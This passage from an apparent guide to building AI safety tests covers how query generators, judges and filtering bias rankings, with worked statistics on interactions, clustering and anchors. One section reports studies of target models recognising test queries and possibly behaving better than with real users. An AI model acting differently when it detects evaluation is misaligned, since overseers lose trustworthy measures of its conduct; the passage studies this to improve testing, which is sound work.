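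*BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a method for drawing out unwanted behaviour, allows a direct comparison of the generator's effect with the judge's. It tested whether one small Qwen model encouraged self-harm, with Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each serving as generator and judge. The table shows how often the judge found the behaviour.

| | Gemma 4 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 as generator | 99.5% | 96.0% |
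| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as generator | 97.7% | 89.6% |

Changing the generator lowered the rate by 1.8 or 6.4 points, depending on the judge, while changing the judge lowered it by 3.5 or 8.1 points, depending on the generator. The judge mattered slightly more here, but three of the four rates are so close to 100% that they leave little room for either effect.

When comparing targets, the choice of auditor may matter more than the choice of judge. Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between judges is about how strict to be, which affects all targets alike and largely cancels when one target's score is subtracted from another's. The auditor's influence doesn't cancel, because a different auditor can change which target looks safer. Rotation could therefore improve a ranking even when the judge's wording makes the absolute failure rate unreliable.

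### Whether targets recognise the queries

A target model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would with a real user. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) cites Needham and colleagues (2025), who showed that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use with some reliability. Query wording is only one of the clues that could reveal a test.

Chalkidis studied that clue with prompts on political topics. Some came from real users, some were filled-in templates, and some came from Claude Opus 4.8, which was given 20 real prompts to imitate. Three people and three models ranked the prompts in 120 sets, each with one prompt of each kind, by how likely a real person was to have typed them. The table shows how often each kind came first, with ties shared.

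| Ranked by | Real prompts | Claude's prompts | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 36.1% | 24.7% |
| Models | 39.5% | 45.0% | 15.5% |

Both groups found Claude's prompts about as believable as real ones, or more so. The models marked down the templates much more than the people did, so a human reviewer may approve a query that looks artificial to a target. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also found that people often mistook a model's rewritten prompts for real ones, but a target might still notice the difference. Chalkidis didn't test whether models behave differently when a prompt looks artificial.

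Neither study mixed generators, so there is no direct evidence that mixing them makes queries harder to recognise. There is also reason to expect little benefit, because a target usually sees one query at a time and can't tell that other models wrote the rest. If it recognises 80% of one generator's queries and 40% of another's, it will recognise 60% of an equal mixture, which is better than using the first generator alone but worse than using the second alone. Giving every generator real users' messages to imitate, as Chalkidis did with Claude, may help more, although the study had no comparison set of queries that Claude wrote without them.

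## How can a builder test whether rotation worked?

A builder can have every target answer every generator's queries, then check whether any target does unusually well on a particular generator's queries. This shows whether a generator's queries favor that generator or related models. Detecting a bias that all the generators share requires queries written by people.

### Reading a crossed table

Suppose models A, B and C each write a safety test, and each model takes all three tests. The scores are invented, and a higher score means a safer model.

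| Target | A's test | B's test | C's test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 81 | 81 | 84 |
| B | 78 | 87 | 78 | 81 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 84 | 78 |
| Mean | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |

A builder who used only C's test would put C first. The pooled means put C last.

Each score splits into four parts:

> score = overall mean + target effect + generator effect + interaction

The target effect is a target's mean minus the overall mean, which gives +3 for A, 0 for B and −3 for C. The generator effect is a test's mean minus the overall mean, which is zero for all three tests here because they are equally hard. The *interaction* is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. For A on its own test, it is 90 − 81 − 3 − 0 = +6. Each model has an interaction of +6 on its own test and −3 on the other two.

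A generator effect moves every target's score by the same amount, so it can't change their order. If C's test were six points harder, the scores in its column would be 75, 72 and 78, and C would still have the highest. An interaction can change the order if it shifts one target relative to another by more than the gap between them. C is 6 points behind A overall, but on C's test the interaction adds 6 points to C and subtracts 3 from A, a swing of 9 that puts C ahead by 3.

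The interactions in each row add up to zero, so an equal mixture always removes them from the comparison of means, but the means can still be wrong. If all three generators wrote queries that suit a cautious target, its target effect would be higher, and nothing in the table would look wrong. Each generator also keeps a third of its nine-point advantage over an equally safe model that wrote no queries.

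Some apparent interaction will be due to chance. With 150 queries per test, a score of 81% has a standard error of about 3.2 points. In the invented table, the three scores on a model's own test average 87 and the other six average 78. The standard error of that 9-point difference is about 2.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A 3-point advantage would be easy to miss, and a builder would need about 670 queries per generator for an 80% chance of detecting it.

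As with self-bias, writing more queries doesn't shrink an interaction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about judges, that only adding judges reduces the error that comes from particular judges favouring particular systems.

### Telling bias from difficulty

A simpler check compares a family's score on its own queries with its score on other families' queries. Zheng and colleagues did this in *BenchBench* for eight families on English computer science questions. They warn that a family may score lower on its own questions only because it writes harder ones. Their figures allow a rough correction for difficulty. In the table, "easiness" is how many percentage points higher all the targets scored on a family's questions than on the other generators' questions. The last two columns are calculations that don't appear in the paper.

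| Family | Own-family gap | Easiness of its questions | Gap minus easiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Other models also do badly on Qwen3's questions, so correcting for how easy the questions are turns Qwen3's apparent disadvantage on its own questions into a small advantage. Llama's small advantage disappears after the correction. Claude's disadvantage remains, but it is based on one model's answers to 243 questions. The correction is rough because the easiness figures include results from the family's own models and leave out questions that a judge had to mark.

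A builder can measure difficulty more cleanly with neutral targets. Von Arx and colleagues, for example, included targets that they had not used to build either version of their code-security test.

*RankJudge* (2026) found an interaction large enough to change its leaderboard. It tests how well 21 models pick the worse of two conversations and identify what went wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations for the published version, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller parallel set from the same source material. On the parallel set, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd place to 7th and Opus rose from 11th to 3rd. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both.

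The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.917 for all 21 models and 0.979 without the two generators. The two generators changed rank the most, so a builder who looked only at the first figure might have underestimated how much the choice of generator mattered. The exact ranks are uncertain because the parallel set had only 107 usable pairs of conversations, compared with 652 in the published set.

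When targets vary widely in ability, a high rank correlation can also hide changes near the top. In *IDP-Bench*, the targets ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the rank correlation between generators was about 0.93. Yet when the generator changed, Qwen2.5-32B went from 0.6 points behind Llama-3.1-70B to 3.2 points ahead. With 17 scenarios this may be chance, but a builder who cares about the top of the ranking should check the top targets separately.

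### A crossed design with six generators

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models can tell a test from real use by showing them transcripts of conversations and asking which kind each one was. In one experiment, six models classified real coding sessions in which the same six models had been the assistant, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing of classifier and assistant. The classifiers correspond to targets in a safety test because they are the models being measured.

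| Source of variation in the classifications | Share |
|---|---|
| Model that classified the transcript | 27.08% |
| Model that generated the transcript | 11.25% |
| Interaction between the two | 3.21% |
| Everything else | 58.47% |

Every classifying model rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. There was little sign that models scored transcripts from their own family differently. On a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test), those transcripts averaged 0.498 and the rest averaged 0.521. The interaction between generator and classifier was also small, at 3.21 percentage points, and the paper's figures imply that about 0.8 of those points would have appeared by chance. So each generator mostly shifted all the classifying models' scores in the same direction.

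The experiment behind the 11.25% figure is more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of generator bias in test queries. In its sessions, people wrote the user's messages and models wrote the replies, whereas a generator of test queries writes the user's side. Li and colleagues also cut each conversation down to the user's first message and the first reply, and the generator then accounted for 2.8% of the variation. When each classifying model replaced the original reply with its own, the share fell to 1.0%, which reflects only differences in what people had asked each model to do.

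It also reports that replacing as many as the last nine messages of a conversation left the generator's share between 8.4% and 11.3%, so a builder can't remove a generator's influence from a long conversation by rewriting only the end.

### When the mixture causes the distortion

A generator effect can't change the ranking of targets that all answer the same queries, but it can distort a comparison between two kinds of query. *EvalDetectBench* had this problem because it measures how well a model distinguishes tests from real conversations. If the real conversations come from a mixture of generators, a model's score depends partly on how it reacts to their styles.

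A test of refusals could go wrong in the same way. Suppose targets refuse one generator's queries 5 percentage points more often than another's, whatever the subject. If the first generator wrote 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests would differ by (0.80 − 0.20) × 5 = 3 points even for a target that couldn't tell them apart. Having each generator write the same share of the harmful requests as of the harmless ones removes this difference.

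Li and colleagues tried to correct their mixture afterwards. They grouped the real conversations by generator family and by whether the model was chatting or using tools, and put each group's scores on the same scale as scores for the classifying model's own family. They then blended 10% of the adjusted score with 90% of the original, because some groups were too small for a full adjustment to be reliable.

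This raised the rank correlation with their preferred reference, which used only own-family conversations, from 0.83 to 0.89. With six models and no ties, that is the smallest possible increase. The reference is also imperfect, so this result is weak support for correcting a mixture statistically when a builder could balance it from the start.

Uneven shares of queries can also bring back an interaction that an equal mixture would remove. In the invented table, C overtakes B if C writes more than about 56% of the queries and A and B split the rest. The permissive model in the earlier failover example wrote just over that share of the self-harm queries. A builder can correct for this by scoring each generator's queries separately and averaging the scores with equal weight, but a generator with only a few queries will add a lot of noise to the average.

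Filtering can unbalance a set that started out even. In *RankJudge*, 140 of 171 conversations with an unnecessary refusal reached the final set, compared with 30 of 174 with a disorganised reply. These counts compare types of flaw, but a filter could remove queries from different generators just as unevenly. The builder should count each generator's queries both before and after filtering.

### Checks on a finished test

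All the checks depend on good records. For each query, the builder should save the generator's exact version, the generation prompt, the category, any earlier refusals and the filter's decision. Counting the queries for each combination of generator, prompt and category will then show scheduling faults and missing combinations.

Next, the builder can report each target's score on each generator's queries. These scores can show whether a generator's queries are far too easy or too hard, and whether a target does well only on queries from related models. Readers can also recalculate the ranking without a generator they distrust.

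A builder can test whether a conclusion depends on a single generator by *leaving one generator out* at a time. The table shows this test on the invented scores. Its last row instead excludes each target's own queries.

| Queries counted | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84 | 81 | 78 |
| Without A's | 81 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| Without B's | 85.5 | 78 | 79.5 |
| Without C's | 85.5 | 82.5 | 75 |
| Without the target's own | 81 | 78 | 75 |

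The ranking changes when A's or B's queries are removed, so it is fragile. But the new rankings aren't more accurate. Removing A's queries takes away A's advantage while B and C keep theirs, so B moves into first place. Leaving out a generator is most informative about targets unrelated to any of the generators.

*Own-family exclusion* scores each target without the queries that it or its relatives wrote. In the last row, this removes the advantage from all three models and restores the order. Its weakness is that the targets are no longer scored on the same queries. If the queries C wrote were six points harder for every model, A would score 78, and B and C would tie at 75, because only C's score would exclude those harder queries.

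The builder can avoid this by comparing two targets only on queries that neither of their families wrote. On A's test, B beats C by 78 to 75, however hard C's test is. This comparison uses fewer queries. In the 600-query design, two generators from different families, when compared as targets, would share 300 neutral queries, provided that neither has a relative among the other generators.

*EpiQAL* (2026), a test of reasoning about epidemiology, made a similar exclusion when it compared versions written by two generators. It left out target models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, so that any agreement couldn't come from models doing well on questions written by their own family. The rank correlations between the two versions were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 on the test's three parts. The second generator's version used only 50 articles for each part, so the 0.76 could reflect a real difference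 or the small sample.

To look for habits that all the generators share, the builder needs a subset of human-written queries covering the same categories. Comparing the gap between targets on each set is more useful than comparing raw scores, because the human-written queries may be harder or easier for every target. If target A leads target B by 3 points on generated queries but trails by 10 on human-written ones, the generated test has probably missed something or favoured A.

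A small human subset can detect only large differences. If two targets each score about 80% on 100 human queries and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4 points. Halving that error would take 400 queries. Reading the human queries may reveal more than scoring them, because even one message about a bathroom heater can expose a hazard missing from all the generated queries.

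### How much information 600 queries carry

The usual standard error assumes that queries are independent. But queries from one generator under one prompt tend to be similar, so a target that handles one well is a little more likely to handle another well. Statisticians call such a group of queries a *cluster*.

The 600-query design has 12 combinations of generator and prompt, each with 50 queries. Suppose that scores within a combination have a correlation of only 0.02. The variance of a target's average score then grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

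> design effect = 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

The 600 queries carry about as much information as 600 ÷ 1.98 = 303 independent ones. For a target that scores 80%, the standard error rises from 1.6 to 2.3 points.

Writing more queries with the same generators and prompts has a limited effect. In the same 12 combinations, 2,400 queries are equivalent to 482 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 12 ÷ 0.02 = 600. Giving each generator 12 prompts instead of three would spread the original 600 queries over 48 combinations. If the prompts differ in substance and the correlation stays at 0.02, those 600 queries would be equivalent to 488 independent ones, about the same as quadrupling the number of queries.

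A builder doesn't have to guess the correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that works from the scores:

> clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

In this formula, n is the number of queries, sᵢ is the score on query i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different queries in the same cluster. If queries in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary error. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters as well as the number of questions.

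Twelve clusters are too few for the formula to be very reliable. The 600-query design also has only 12 queries in each risk category, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against standard error bars for fewer than a few hundred data points. A builder can report category scores as counts, such as 9 safe replies out of 12, and avoid using them to rank targets.

When two targets answer the same queries, the builder should calculate the difference on each query and then find the error of the average difference. If the targets' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but the paper's formula gives a half.) Pairing also removes the generator effect, because a hard set of queries lowers both scores. The interaction between generator and target remains within each cluster, so the builder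 should still use the clustered version of the formula. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library for these clustered and paired calculations.

### The cost of keeping a mixed set

Generators differ in how many usable queries they write. Zheng and colleagues discarded 3.5% of GPT-5 mini's questions and 14.1% of Qwen3-Next's. At those rates, if each model wrote 150 queries, about 145 of GPT-5 mini's and 129 of Qwen3-Next's would remain. The builder can ask the weaker generator for replacements, but this risks keeping more flawed queries that the filter misses. The builder can also accept unequal numbers and weight the scores.

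Equal numbers don't guarantee equal influence, either. If every target passes all of one generator's 150 queries, those queries can't affect the ranking, and the other three generators decide it. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, studied how much individual items contribute. Their model gives each item a difficulty and a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the item separates safer targets from less safe ones:

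> probability of a safe reply = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the target's overall safety, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. When a is close to zero, safe and unsafe targets do about equally well on the item. Discrimination varied widely across six established safety benchmarks. On one, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, so many of its items did little to separate the models. A builder could compare the average discrimination of each generator's queries to see which generators' queries most affect the ranking. Estimating discrimination requires results from many targets, though, and Spagliardi and colleagues had at least 29 for each benchmark.

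Developers also retire old models. The saved queries still work, but the builder can't add queries from the same model or rerun the generation to measure how much it varies by chance. A newer model from the same developer is a different generator, and its queries have their own difficulty and patterns.

This makes versions of a test hard to compare. Suppose a target scores 82 on the first version, and its successor scores 78 on a second version with new generators. The successor may be less safe, or the queries may be harder. If several unchanged targets score 5 points lower on average on the second version, the successor has probably improved by about 1 point. The builder therefore has to keep some old targets available, but developers retire old targets too.

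A builder can also carry some old queries over as *anchors*. Spagliardi and colleagues found that small fixed subsets, with 80% to 99.8% fewer items than the whole benchmarks, could reproduce the benchmarks' rankings of targets that weren't used to choose the subsets. A builder should choose anchors from each generator separately, because picking the most discriminating queries overall could produce anchors that come mostly from one generator.

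Changing some parts of the pipeline may affect results less than changing the generator. *SSP-Bench* (2026) rebuilt its safety test after replacing the panel of models that steers how hard the items are. The new panel refused 76.8% of items and the old one 58.6%, yet the targets' average refusal rate moved by only 0.1 points and about 4% of target pairs changed order. The panel didn't write the queries, so this doesn't show that replacing a generator would have as little effect.

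Anchors can leak like any other test item. A builder can keep them private and retire a few with each version, but each retirement weakens the link to the old scores.
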